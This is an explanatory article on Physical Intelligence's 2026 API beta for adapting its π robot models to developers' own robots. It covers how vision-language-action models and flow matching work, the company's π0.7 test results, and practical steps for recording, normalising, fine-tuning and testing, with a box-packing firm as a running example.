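# Physical Intelligence's October 2026 API beta for robot models: what it offers developers

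## What Physical Intelligence announced on 13 October 2026

On 13 October 2026, the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence (PI) opened the Pi API to outside developers as a beta, a trial release that may still change. The API, or application programming interface, lets developers' own software use PI's artificial-intelligence models. Developers can use the service to adapt models to robots and run the models over a network.

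A developer who already has a robot uploads data from it, and PI further trains one of its models on that data using its own computers. The developer then runs the resulting model on the robot through a hosted gateway, so the model stays on a server and the robot reaches it over the network. The developer uses the robot's failures to decide what data to collect next, then repeats the process. The launch post, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), includes a diagram of this loop.

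Former Google DeepMind researchers and academics from Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, founded PI in 2024, according to Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026). The company makes models for robots that others build. Its home page gives its goal as a model that "will control any robot to do any task".

Karol Hausman, PI's chief executive, gave the reasoning in *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a 2025 podcast interview with Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors. He pointed out that more than a decade ago, robots could already clean a whole house if a person steered them. So the arms and grippers were good enough, and the robots only lacked something to steer them. This argument seems right for jobs that a person can do through a robot's own cameras and grippers, but it is weaker for jobs where even a skilled operator would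 fail.

Hausman also worried that robotics start-ups begin with a general vision, pick one application, cut corners to make it work and end up as, say, a warehouse-picking company. When the interviewers asked what PI would sell instead, he said the company did not know yet. The API is an answer, but a very new one. Two weeks after the launch, Dina, citing Bloomberg's sources, wrote that PI had no revenue, even as it was discussing a valuation of about $20 billion with investors.

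### How a robot model packs a box

A small firm might want its two-armed robot to pack boxes by unfolding a carton, putting the goods in and closing the flaps. Roboticists call the robot's physical form its embodiment, which includes its joints, grippers, cameras and controls. The policy is the trained model that determines what this robot does next, given what its cameras show now.

Engineers first tried to write the rules for such behaviour by hand. Later they trained separate programs to locate the carton, plan a path and move the arm. According to Hausman, this approach failed at the hand-overs between programs. PI uses a single model that turns images directly into movements.

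The usual model of this kind is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images, the robot's current state and a written instruction, and outputs movements. Google introduced the term in July 2023 with a model named RT-2, which Lee (2026) describes in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. Google's system sent RT-2 an instruction and a picture from the robot's camera, and RT-2 returned a short list of numbers, including three for where the gripper should go, three for its angle and one for how far it should open. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the cycle repeated, perhaps dozens of times for one task.

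The language part brings in knowledge that the robot recordings don't contain. Google's researchers put a Coke can on a counter beside framed photographs of celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did, although she appeared nowhere in the robot data. The model had learned her face and name from the internet and the movement from the robots. Hausman, who was on the RT-2 team, has described this as the moment the approach clicked for them. For the packing firm, an instruction such as "put the blue mug in first" might work even if nobody had recorded the robot handling a blue mug.

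At each turn, PI's models output a series of target positions, called an action chunk. Tobi Springenberg, a researcher at PI, said in the Sequoia interview that a chunk covers about the next 50 time steps, or a second or two of movement. One chunk might move the left gripper to a flap, and the next might fold the flap.

A VLA has to learn its movements from examples. These are normally demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing a task, usually while a person steers it. Language models could learn from the internet, but nobody had a comparable collection of robot movements, so for RT-2 Google's workers spent 17 months steering 13 robots through more than 130,000 tasks. A firm that just wants a robot to pack boxes cannot collect data on that scale.

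Splitting the training into two stages gets around this problem. In pre-training, a company such as Physical Intelligence trains a model on data from many robots and tasks, plus some internet material. The result is a robot foundation model, which can be a starting point for jobs its makers did not have in mind. In fine-tuning, a much smaller set of recordings, from the packing robot alone, adapts the model to that robot's arms and cartons. When Physical Intelligence presented its first model, π0, in October 2024, it compared this to the way a person learns a new skill quickly by drawing on a lifetime of experience, and said a general robot model could likewise specialise with modest amounts of data. At that point this was as much a hope as a finding, and the amount of data needed depends a good deal on the task.

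Inference means running the trained model to produce the robot's movements, either on a computer inside the robot or on a server elsewhere. The Pi API uses hosted inference, in which a server runs the model and sends actions to the robot over the network. This approach is as old as VLAs. Google ran RT-2 in a data centre because the model was too big to run on the robot.

### What a robot API asks of its user

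In February, well before the launch, Physical Intelligence (2026) compared developing robot applications with developing language applications. A developer with an idea for a language app can send text to an existing model and get text back, without training anything. Someone with an idea for a robot had to write controllers, build data pipelines and train models before starting on the application. PI said it wanted to let roboticists use its models the way software developers use language models.

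The comparison is useful but a little too favorable to robotics. In *具身智能，也到了 API 时刻？*, a Chinese article on the new robot services, Li (2026) judged that opening a robot model to outsiders is much more demanding than opening a language model, because the robot has to adapt to its own body, make sense of the site and carry on after an error. Much of the article promotes Dexmal, a Chinese rival of PI, but the point holds regardless.

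The first difference from a language model is the robot's body. Text has the same form for every customer, but gripper positions depend on the robot. The same numbers send a longer arm to a different place, and a robot with two arms needs a second row of them. Moving a camera by a hand's breadth changes every picture. So the packing firm will usually have to record demonstrations and fine-tune before the model does useful work, whereas a chatbot builder can start with a written prompt and get a sensible reply within a minute. Li reports that when Dream Labs, another company with a robot API, tested its model in simulation on various robot bodies, fine-tuning raised instruction-following scores on most of them but not all.

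Chen Xiangyu, a robotics student and former start-up team member, sees the same difficulty in 钛媒体's *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？*, an article on how China's robotics industry took the news. He thinks the gateway, log-ins, logs and billing are much like those of a language-model API and fairly well understood. In his view, the hard part is making a model that still works after a stranger has fine-tuned it on their own data, and then works again on another robot at another site.

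Each new chunk also has to arrive before the current one runs out. If 50 steps last a second or two, each step lasts roughly 20 to 40 milliseconds. A one-second pause matters more in a robot than in a chatbot. If a packing robot pauses with a carton half folded, the cardboard may spring open, and goods on a moving belt will no longer be where the last picture showed them. Hosted inference adds network delay to the model's computing time, and PI acknowledged in the launch post that some early users had connection problems.

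The largest difference from a chatbot is probably what happens after a mistake. A chatbot user who gets a bad answer can ask again, but a robot's bad grasp leaves a crushed flap, and the next image the model receives shows a situation that perhaps no demonstration contained. Springenberg gave an example very close to the packing firm's. A PI robot folded small cardboard boxes for chocolates well until a new shipment of cardboard arrived with poor perforations. The sheets stuck together, so the robot put two on the table instead of one, and it had to learn to separate them and put the second one back. He used the story to argue for training on real machines, since anyone writing a simulator would have supplied the sheets one at a time.

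Repairs of this sort can take little data. In another of PI's tasks, making espresso, the robot pressed down on the coffee grounds so hard that it almost lifted itself off the table, and 30 to 50 recordings with human corrections made it gentler. The interviewer asked whether this also made the robot better at folding boxes. Springenberg said that in this case it did not. PI can use the same method on other tasks, but for now an improvement on one task mostly doesn't transfer to others, though he expected more transfer as the scale grows. If he is right about the present, PI cannot fix the packing firm's failures in advance by fixing somebody else's, so the firm has to find its own.

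The acceptable failure rate depends on the job. Hausman argued that many tasks are fine at 95 per cent reliability, and that this makes robots easier to deploy than self-driving cars. At that rate, a robot that packs 100 boxes an hour would need a person's help with five of them. This can still be worthwhile, but someone has to be available to help. Ultra, a PI partner whose robots pack online orders, has a remote team that steps in when the model fails, and each intervention also yields data for the next round of training.

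The main part of PI's product is arguably the loop of collecting demonstrations, training, testing on the robot, and using the failures to decide what to collect next. PI wrote that this remedy had been much the same for quite different problems in its early collaborations, among them a garment that was inside out, an ingredient that would not stay in a scoop and a part that landed in the wrong position. PI built the API so that developers could repeat the loop without PI's staff, but developers must interpret the failures themselves. In a packing task, for example, they must work out which step goes wrong and whether the next recordings should start from a fresh carton or from one that is already crooked.

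### Why PI launched it

PI's first reason for offering the API is that its downloadable models are difficult to adapt. It has let anyone download π0 since February 2025, and later added π0.5. PI thinks such models already reduce the data and effort a new task needs, but adapting them still takes machine-learning infrastructure, computing power and complex data pipelines. A logistics firm may have nobody who can run a training job. The API moves this work to PI and lets PI quickly replace the models behind the service as newer ones appear.

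Gashero, an engineer cited in the 钛媒体 article, thought the service was closer to AI infrastructure (managed fine-tuning, cloud inference and an evaluation loop) than to a robot brain for sale. That fairly describes what customers use directly, but it leaves out the underlying pre-trained model. Whether the service is worth more than rented computers depends almost entirely on how much that model's pre-training helps on an unfamiliar robot.

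PI's second reason is the number of possible uses. It wrote that robotic construction, robotic surgery and warehouse automation would each take an entire company, and that the task would be insurmountable if every such company also had to solve physical intelligence from scratch. Hausman had voiced the same worry about start-ups that narrow their work to a single application. With an API, other companies can specialise, as the packing firm can in boxes, while PI's model stays general.

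Dream Labs also opened an API in October, charging by the hour of robot operation, and Dexmal had put models in the cloud for developers in July. Li gives two reasons for the timing. Some models now transfer to new robot bodies well enough to be worth sharing. And as models grow, running them on a robot's own computer uses more power, produces more heat, shortens battery life and costs more, which makes a server more attractive despite the delay.

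The last reason is that PI can learn from how people use its models. It wrote that wider use shows it the potential and limits of its current models, which helps it make the next ones more broadly applicable. In 2025, Hausman said that nobody can fully predict how good a newly trained model will be and that someone has to test it; after PI released its models openly, people applied them to driving, surgical robots and agriculture, which was more than PI had imagined. PI depends on users to report problems with downloaded models, but a hosted model handles requests through PI's own service, so PI could see more.

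In the same interview, Hausman went further than the launch post on this point. He expected working robots to become the largest source of training data, bigger than the internet, at a cost that is "basically negative" because the robots would earn money while they recorded. A developer with valuable data will want to know whether it is agreeing to help Physical Intelligence learn where a model fails or to supply recordings for training the next one.

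## Which models the API gives access to

Developers in the beta get what PI calls its "latest models". PI's launch post says the newest of them already gives partners "more data-efficient fine-tuning and improved capability", but it doesn't give a version number for the service. The caption of its workflow diagram only mentions fine-tuning "a π model". PI also advertises its latest models on its home page, and neither Li nor 钛媒体 names a version. Developers in the beta may well see a model name when they start a training job, but outsiders can't tell whether the packing firm's robot would run on π0.7, the newest model PI has publicly described, or on an unpublished successor. The plural "models" may also mean that developers can choose between several.

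This makes PI's claims about the newest model hard to assess. PI had just been discussing π0 and π0.5, so it probably meant that the new model needs less data than those two, but it didn't say how much less. A firm that pays people to steer a robot to record demonstrations would save far more if the model needed 90% fewer of them than if it needed 10% fewer.

The published models are still a useful guide to what a customer might get, because PI has explained how they work and tested the latest one at length.

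### From π0 to π0.7

| Model | Published | Main addition | Weights in PI's public repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | October 2024 | One policy for many tasks and robots, with a separate network for movement | Yes |
| π0.5 | April 2025 | Work in homes that were not in the training data | Yes |
| π0.6 | Late 2025 | Better transfer between robot bodies than π0.5 | No |
| π*0.6 | November 2025 | Learning from the robot's own attempts | No |
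| MEM | March 2026 | Short-term and long-term memory | No |
| π0.7 | April 2026 | Prompts that describe how to do a task as well as what to do | No |

Physical Intelligence's *openpi* repository also holds π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that produces movements differently. The company pre-trained all three open models on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. When it open-sourced π0, it also released code for fine-tuning and some versions already fine-tuned for simple tasks on common research robots. Outside developers depend on the company for access to any model newer than π0.5.

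*From π0 to π0.7*, a tutorial on these models, cautions that the sequence it describes is its author's personal synthesis and that PI may not have followed one strict roadmap, despite the orderly version numbers. It treats the series as a set of answers to the question of what information a robot policy should take into account without losing its ability to react quickly.

π0 took only the usual inputs of a vision-language-action (VLA) model. π0.5 added an intermediate instruction, so that a task like "clean the kitchen" could be turned into a step like "open the fridge door", and PI showed it cleaning kitchens and bedrooms it had never been in. PI trained π*0.6 with RECAP, a method that uses reinforcement learning to improve a policy based on how well its own attempts turn out.

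MEM (Multi-Scale Embodied Memory) lets a model use earlier observations, which PI says makes tasks longer than ten minutes possible. Memory matters in short tasks too. In one of PI's tests, a robot must put exactly two scoops of coffee beans into a grinder. After the first scoop, the kitchen looks much as it did before, so the current image alone isn't enough for a policy to determine whether to stop.

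### How a π model produces a movement

π0 introduced a two-part design that π0.7 still uses. The larger part is a vision-language model, which its makers have already trained on images and text. PI built π0.7 on Google's Gemma 3, which has about 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Some 400 million of these form an image encoder, which turns each picture into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). The instruction and the joint positions also become vectors, and the model combines them all.

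The smaller part, the action expert, has 860 million parameters and uses the larger network's internal activity to produce the action chunk. In the π0.7 tests, PI's robots carried out only the first 15 or 25 of a chunk's 50 steps before switching to a new chunk.

Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, the paper on the April model, give the general training objective for such models:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta\left(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t\right)\right]$$

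$\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of recordings, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over that collection. The chunk $a_{t:t+H}$ is the recorded movements from time $t$ over the next $H$ steps. The observations $o_{t-T:t}$ are the camera images and joint positions from the $T$ steps up to time $t$, and $C_t$ is the prompt. The term $\pi_\theta(\ldots)$ is the probability the model gives to the recorded movements. Training therefore adjusts the parameters to make the recorded movements likely, given the observations and the prompt.

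That probability is hard to compute. A robot with two six-jointed arms and two grippers needs 14 numbers at each step, so a chunk has 700. Training a network to output one best guess for all 700 would be easy, but the guess can be wrong when people do a task in different ways. If half the demonstrators reach for a carton flap from the left and half from the right, the best single guess is the average, and the gripper runs into the middle of the carton.

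Flow matching avoids this by teaching the network to turn random numbers into a plausible chunk little by little. In its standard form, each training example starts with a recorded chunk $A$, the same thing as $a_{t:t+H}$ above. The computer draws a block of random noise $\varepsilon$ of the same size and a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1, then mixes them:

$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

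At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the recorded movement. The straight path from one to the other has the direction $A - \varepsilon$, and the network learns to predict this direction from the mixture:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert v_\theta\left(A^{\tau}, \tau, o_{t-T:t}, C_t\right) - (A-\varepsilon)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

$L(\theta)$ is the loss, the error that training reduces. $v_\theta$ is the action expert's output, with one value for each of the 700 numbers. The double bars with the square add up the squared errors, and $\mathbb{E}$ is now an average over recordings, noise and values of $\tau$. Ai and colleagues note that flow matching optimises an approximate lower bound on the log-probability in the first formula, because the network never computes the probability itself.

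When the robot is working there is no recorded chunk, so the computer starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in $N$ small steps:

$$A^{\tau+1/N} = A^{\tau} + \frac{1}{N}\, v_\theta\left(A^{\tau}, \tau, o_{t-T:t}, C_t\right)$$

In π0.7, $N$ is 5. The images and instruction stay the same during these steps, so only the small action expert has to run five times.

The carton shows why this works better than averaging. Suppose the movement is a single number, with −1 for reaching from the left and +1 for reaching from the right, and half the demonstrations are at each. If the noise starts at 0.5, a perfectly trained network would take it through 0.40, 0.33, 0.34 and 0.60 to 1.00. The first step goes towards the middle because pure noise gives no information about which side to choose. After that, the small lean to the right has more and more influence, and the gripper ends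 up reaching from the right. Starting at −0.5 would give the same values with minus signs, and the gripper would reach from the left.

Later models kept this denoising loop but were trained differently. In January 2025, PI introduced FAST, which compresses a movement into a short series of symbols that a network can predict like words. PI said this made training five times faster. π0-FAST instead produces its movements as these symbols, one after another, without a denoising loop.

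PI then combined both methods in an approach it calls knowledge insulation. The large network learns by predicting FAST symbols and the action expert learns by flow matching, but the action expert's errors do not change the large network. This helps the large network keep what it learned from the internet, such as what a mug looks like. PI trained π0.7 and the open π0.5 this way.

### What PI found when it tested π0.7

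The biggest change in π0.7 is in the prompt $C_t$. During training, PI added to the instruction each recording's length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a note of whether the robot was making a mistake. Some examples also included subgoal images, which show what the scene should look like a few seconds later. When the robot is running, a separate image model generates these images, and the prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a fast pace.

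The labels let PI train on bad recordings, including failures, without teaching the model to fail. Ai and colleagues ranked their laundry recordings by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30, 50 and 80 per cent and on the full set, each with and without labels, making eight models in all. With labels, performance kept rising as they added worse recordings, whereas without labels the extra data could make the model worse. The packing firm's first recordings will probably be uneven too, so labels could help it a lot if the API accepts them.

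Physical Intelligence's blog post *π0.7* (2026), which accompanied the paper, compares π0.7 with versions of π*0.6 that the company had trained separately for single jobs. The general model, π0.7, had success rates similar to these specialists' at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. It also completed more boxes per hour than the box-building specialist, and more of the hardest laundry items.

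PI included the specialists' own runs in π0.7's training data, and π0.7 did clearly worse when PI left out all the recordings from such test runs. The result is impressive, but it doesn't mean that a general model becomes expert at a job nobody has trained it for.

PI also tested how well π0.7 follows instructions, using 14 sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. It followed far more of them than π0.5 or π0.6 did. In a harder test, the robot had to put dishes in the rubbish and rubbish in the dish bin, the opposite of everything in its recordings. Earlier models tended to ignore the instruction and tidy up as usual, while π0.7 mostly followed it. Developers could see the same problem after fine-tuning. If every recording shows the robot packing the mug first, the policy may do that whatever the instruction says.

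The most important experiment for the API tested π0.7 on folding shirts with an unfamiliar robot. PI had collected most of its folding data on a small robot with two light arms. It then ran π0.7 on a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier, without any recordings of those arms folding laundry. Each trial started with a T-shirt flat on the table and counted as a success only if the robot made all three folds accurately and the result got full marks for neatness.

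For comparison, PI recruited ten of its most experienced operators, who had steered robots for an average of 375 hours. None had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. Each made three attempts without practice.

| | Average progress through the task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert operators on the UR5e arms | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7 with generated subgoal images | 85.6% | 80% |

With only 30 human attempts, the operators' true success rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower, so the close match is partly luck. The result is still strong because π0.7 adapted the old movements instead of copying them. On the small robot, operators usually tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e arms, π0.7 gripped from straight above, which suits their size and position better.

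π0.7's training data did include the UR5e arms, though. They were among the least represented robots in it, but PI had recorded them doing other jobs, such as putting a pouch into a backpack. The data also included shirts being folded, so only the combination was new. Many API customers will bring a robot that was not in PI's data at all. All the arms in the paper also had simple two-fingered grippers, so the results are little evidence of how the model would perform on a robot with a five-fingered hand, and no evidence of how it would perform on a wheel loader.

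The shirt-folding test also didn't involve fine-tuning, which is the main thing the API offers. The result suggests that π0.7 has learned something about folding that doesn't depend on one set of arms, and that a customer may therefore need fewer demonstrations. The test doesn't measure how many fewer, which is the figure a customer needs. It also doesn't show whether a model fine-tuned on a few hours of box packing still follows instructions as well as before.

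New tasks were harder than new combinations of robot and task. When PI asked π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot made several false starts and did only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. PI then used those spoken steps to train a second model to give the instructions, and the robot could do the task alone, even though no one had ever steered it through the task. After a long search of the training data, PI found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related material in a public dataset.

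Ai and colleagues admit that in such a large collection it is hard to say which tasks are truly new. They put the success rate at over 90 per cent for many familiar tasks and at 60 to 80 per cent for unfamiliar tasks or combinations. If the packing firm handled 100 boxes an hour at the lower range, 20 to 40 of them would fail. The firm would therefore almost certainly have to fine-tune π0.7 for any job that PI has not already covered.

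### What outside tests show

PI's staff produced all these results on the company's own robots. Outside researchers can most easily test models they can download, so most independent results are for older models. On NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard, π0 succeeded in 27 of 420 trials (6.4 per cent) and ranked 20th, while π0-FAST succeeded in 98 (23.3 per cent) and ranked 18th. The two are variants of the same model, but one succeeded nearly four times as often, so developers have good reason to want to know which one a service is running.

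Newer rivals have also overtaken π0.5 on some measures. *Flex-π* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that runs faster than π0.5 and performs up to two to six times as well as the strongest baselines on precise two-armed tasks with real robots. *Spirit AI, a Chinese Robotics Startup, Tops Nvidia in Physical AI Ranking* (Jungco, 2026) reported in June that a model from the Chinese start-up Spirit AI led the RoboArena leaderboard, ahead of one from NVIDIA.

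Such rankings call for some caution. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that it is very hard to tell which robot policies are better than others. Robotics has many benchmarks but few leaderboards that keep up with new models, and in some cases the only entrants are the policies chosen for the benchmark's original paper.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) presents an index that combines results from several benchmarks into one rating. Each 400 points of lead multiplies a model's odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark by ten. On 23 November, two general language models ranked above every dedicated robot model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 2,051 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second. Astra's lead of about 800 points over π0, PI's first model, gives it odds of roughly 100 to 1 of outscoring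 π0 on the same benchmark.

These models control a robot by writing code, which is very different from how a π model works. The code might find an object in the camera image, calculate where the gripper should go and move the arm there. In July, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of connecting language models to robots, from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions.

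In a newer test, described in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model practises a task five times with a simulated humanoid. It keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested on ten new scenes. This is an alternative to fine-tuning, since the model adapts to the robot without demonstrations or changes to its parameters.

Coding skill explains much, but not all, of the ranking. Across 21 language models, Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between coding scores and robot ratings. But GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating was 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted. Playground believes AI companies have started to train their models specifically for robots, which is plausible, though its data can't confirm it. Dedicated robot models are also improving, but more slowly.

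The language models are still far from replacing a trained robot policy in a warehouse. On the hardest tasks of RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark with real robots, the best language model fully finished only one in ten. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost $115 in model use. These figures seem to include the failed attempts, because Playground calculates that at a success rate of nine in ten, each task would take about 3 minutes and cost $12. Even 3 minutes is much longer than the 36 seconds per box that the packing firm has at 100 boxes an hour.

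Playground expects the nine-in-ten rate within a year if the pace since September continues, but only about one in four at the slower pace of the past two years. A trend based on three months of data could easily not continue. Results also vary a lot between tests. According to Sina Tech's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026), both leading language models scored zero for manipulation on Robots' Last Exam, a new benchmark based on real jobs such as making milk tea.

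None of this is strong evidence about the models behind the Pi API. The PI model in Playground's headline comparison is π0, which was already two years old. Nine of the ten highest-rated policies came out in the three months before 23 November, so π0.7, which dates from April, can hold at most one of the top ten places, and it may rank lower or be missing from the index. Even a score for π0.7 would not show how well the API's models perform, since PI has not tied the API to that version and customers run a model fine-tuned on their own data.

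The API may produce better evidence. A robotics researcher who goes by 硅基漫步 told 钛媒体 that they wanted to train PI's model and an in-house one on the same data and measure the difference in performance. Any robot maker with access to the beta could run this test on its own robot and task, using the same model that customers get.

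## Uploading data and fine-tuning a model for one's own robot

Fine-tuning starts with recordings from the developer's own robot. Physical Intelligence describes the rest of the process only in outline. Public accounts of the API don't give a file format, a minimum amount of data, a list of training options or the length of a training job. Beta users presumably get documentation on these points.

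Openpi, PI's repository for its older open models, is the closest example that outsiders can inspect. Developers use it to do on their own computers the work that the API does on PI's. The file formats, settings and memory figures below come from openpi or its users, and the API may differ on any of them. But any service that accepts data from unfamiliar robots has to solve much the same problems.

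### Recording demonstrations

At the packing firm, a worker steers the two arms through the job while software records the camera images, the positions of the joints and grippers, and the commands sent to them. Each attempt, from flat carton to closed box, is one episode with a written instruction.

When Physical Intelligence released π0, it reported that in its own experience, between 1 and 20 hours of data had been enough to fine-tune the model to a variety of tasks (Physical Intelligence, 2025). The company warned that it did not expect every attempt on other people's robots to succeed.

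Suppose the firm records 10 hours of one-minute demonstrations at 50 steps a second. That gives 600 episodes of 3,000 steps each, or 1.8 million steps. If three cameras each take one image per step, it also gives 5.4 million images. Even at only 224 by 224 pixels, these would take up about 810 gigabytes uncompressed, so the firm would want to store them as compressed video. Somebody also has to clear the table and lay out a new carton after each attempt. If that takes a minute each time, the firm needs 20 hours in total.

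The dataset is less varied than its 1.8 million steps suggest, because neighbouring steps are a fiftieth of a second apart and look almost the same. The number of episodes is a better measure of variety. Even with 600 episodes, a model may learn little about crooked cartons if every episode starts with a straight carton in the same place.

A small test by the robot-arm maker Trossen Robotics shows the risk of fine-tuning on narrow data. The company recorded 50 episodes of a two-armed robot passing a red block from one gripper to the other, in what it calls a highly controlled environment, and fine-tuned π0 on them. The resulting model succeeded with the red block on its second try, and a version based on π0.5 succeeded on its first. The π0 version failed with a wooden block and a blue Lego brick, and it struggled when something disturbed the scene. But Trossen lists only one outcome for each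 case, and it used the instruction "grab red cube" every time, even when there was no red cube. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the failure came from the data rather than the instruction.

Flawless recordings cause a different problem. According to a passage from PI's π0 paper quoted in Trossen's guide, a model trained only on high-quality data is brittle and does not reliably recover from mistakes. If the expert never fumbles a flap, the recordings don't show the robot how to recover when it does. The firm therefore needs some recordings that start from a mess, as well as clean ones that show a fast and consistent way to pack.

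Pauses can also harm training. If the operator stops for three seconds to think, the recording gains 150 steps in which staying still seems to be correct, and a policy can learn to do the same. PI has added a filter for idle moments to the openpi code that trains on DROID, a public collection of recordings from one-armed robots.

### Preparing the data

openpi trains on datasets in the format of LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics library. This is less of a common standard than it sounds. Trossen ended up with three versions of LeRobot, one each for recording, training and running the robot, because openpi's training code could not read the newer version 3 of the dataset format. Dexmal's hosted service accepts version 3, according to Li, so a firm that wanted to try both would have to convert its recordings. The same may be true of the Pi API.

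After that, the developer has to tell the software what each number means. *Normalization statistics*, a document in openpi, sets out the order that π0 expects:

| Place in the list | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1–6 | Joint angles of the left arm, in radians |
| 7 | Left gripper, from 0 (fully open) to 1 (fully closed) |
| 8–13 | Joint angles of the right arm, in radians |
| 14 | Right gripper, from 0 to 1 |
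| 15–16 | Speed of the base, if the robot is mobile |

Other robots often use other conventions. *π0.5 Piper Peg-Insertion LoRA*, a model that one openpi user trained to put a peg into a hole, also uses 14 values for its two arms, but it expresses the gripper opening in metres, up to 0.08. It also predicts joint movements as changes from the current position.

openpi users write one conversion from the robot's data to the model's inputs and another from the model's outputs back to the robot. They do the same for the cameras, so that the picture from the left wrist goes into the model's left-wrist input.

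The worst mistakes cause no error message. The software stops if the robot has the wrong number of joints for the conversion, but if the developer swaps the two wrist cameras, training runs normally and produces a bad policy. If the conversion reverses the gripper values on the way back to the robot, the gripper opens when it should close. Timing errors can also go unreported. A robot that recorded 30 steps a second and plays back 50 will move about 1.7 times too fast.

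The last step is normalisation, which puts all the values on a similar scale so that a joint with a wide range doesn't drown out one with a narrow range. One common method is:

$$x' = 2\,\frac{x-q_{01}}{q_{99}-q_{01}}-1$$

Here $x$ is a recorded value, and $q_{01}$ and $q_{99}$ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of the recorded values. Most results fall between −1 and 1.

The formula can give extreme values for a joint that hardly moves. If the packing robot's left wrist only holds the carton still, $q_{01}$ might be 0.500 radians and $q_{99}$ 0.502. If the wrist then turns to 0.550 just once, the formula gives 49, far outside the range of the other values. Physical Intelligence lists this among the known causes of error growing instead of shrinking during training, and suggests adjusting the limits by hand.

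The developer can also reuse the statistics from pre-training instead of computing new ones. PI provides them for nine robot set-ups, including the UR5e arms of the shirt-folding test. Reusing them makes the new robot's movements look more like the pre-training data, which can help if the robots are similar. PI recommends trying both new and reused statistics and keeping whichever work better. Trossen reused the statistics of ALOHA, a two-armed research robot, for newer arms that were not in π0's training data.

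A good hosted service could catch many of these mistakes. For example, it could replay an uploaded episode on a drawing of the robot, or reject data in which a joint barely moves. PI's announcement describes only the upload itself, so it is unclear whether the Pi API runs such checks. They would matter a great deal to a firm without robotics engineers.

### Running the training job

Fine-tuning continues the training described in the previous section, with each training step using a batch of moments from the firm's recordings. openpi offers two ways to adjust the model. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to some of the model's large tables of numbers:

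$$W' = W + BA$$

$W$ is an original table with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The product $BA$ is the same size as $W$, but training only has to find $r(d+k)$ numbers. For a 2,048 by 2,048 table with $r=16$, that is about 66,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million, or 1.6 per cent as many.

LoRA needs less memory than full fine-tuning because training takes extra memory for every number it changes, and LoRA changes fewer. PI says openpi needs more than 8 gigabytes of graphics memory to run a model, more than 22.5 for LoRA and more than 70 for full fine-tuning. A high-end consumer card is enough for LoRA, while full fine-tuning needs a data-centre processor or several smaller ones. However, LoRA can change the model only in limited ways, which may matter for a robot very unlike those in pre-training.

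An API customer doesn't have to worry about memory, but the fine-tuning method could still affect the quality and price of the result. LoRA would suit a hosted service because the provider could keep one copy of the large model and a small addition for each customer. PI has not disclosed which method it uses.

The length of training is another choice, and published examples differ widely:

| Example | Training steps | Batch size | Moments drawn |
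|---|---|---|---|
| Trossen, π0 with LoRA | 20,000 | 2 | 40,000 |
| Hugging Face, π0.5 | 3,000 | 32 | 96,000 |
| Trossen, π0.5 | 80,000 | 8 | 640,000 |

The middle row comes from a sample command in Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*. With the packing firm's data, that command would draw about 5 per cent as many moments as the dataset contains, and a full pass would take 56,250 steps. The shortfall may matter less than it seems because neighbouring moments are so alike. Too much training, on the other hand, may lead the model to memorise the 50 episodes it is repeatedly trained on. Trossen found that a batch of 8 worked better than a batch of 4, but developers can't determine the right settings for a new task from a table like this.

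The job produces a new set of parameters, called a checkpoint, and a record of how the training error fell. A low error only means that the model predicts the recorded movements well, so a policy with a low error can still drop the carton. One early user, Almond, got a working model after four days of iterating with the API. If those four days included several rounds of recording, training and testing, each round took a day or two at most.

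### Testing on the robot

PI leaves testing to the customer. A sensible first step is a dry run, such as the mode in Trossen's software that logs planned movements without carrying them out. A dry run takes little effort and can reveal a reversed gripper before the robot crushes anything.

The firm then has to decide what counts as a success. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) counted a box-building attempt as a success if the robot turned a flat cardboard sheet into a finished box on the stack within 600 seconds. They also measured throughput, the number of successes per hour, because a success rate alone doesn't show how fast the robot works.

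Short tests are less informative than they look. Suppose the packing robot succeeds in 16 of 20 trials. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true success rates that fit such a result:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

$\hat p$ is the observed rate, here 0.8, and $n$ is the number of trials. With $z=1.96$, the range contains the true rate about 95 per cent of the time. It runs from about 58 to 92 per cent for 16 successes in 20 trials, and from about 71 to 87 per cent for 80 in 100.

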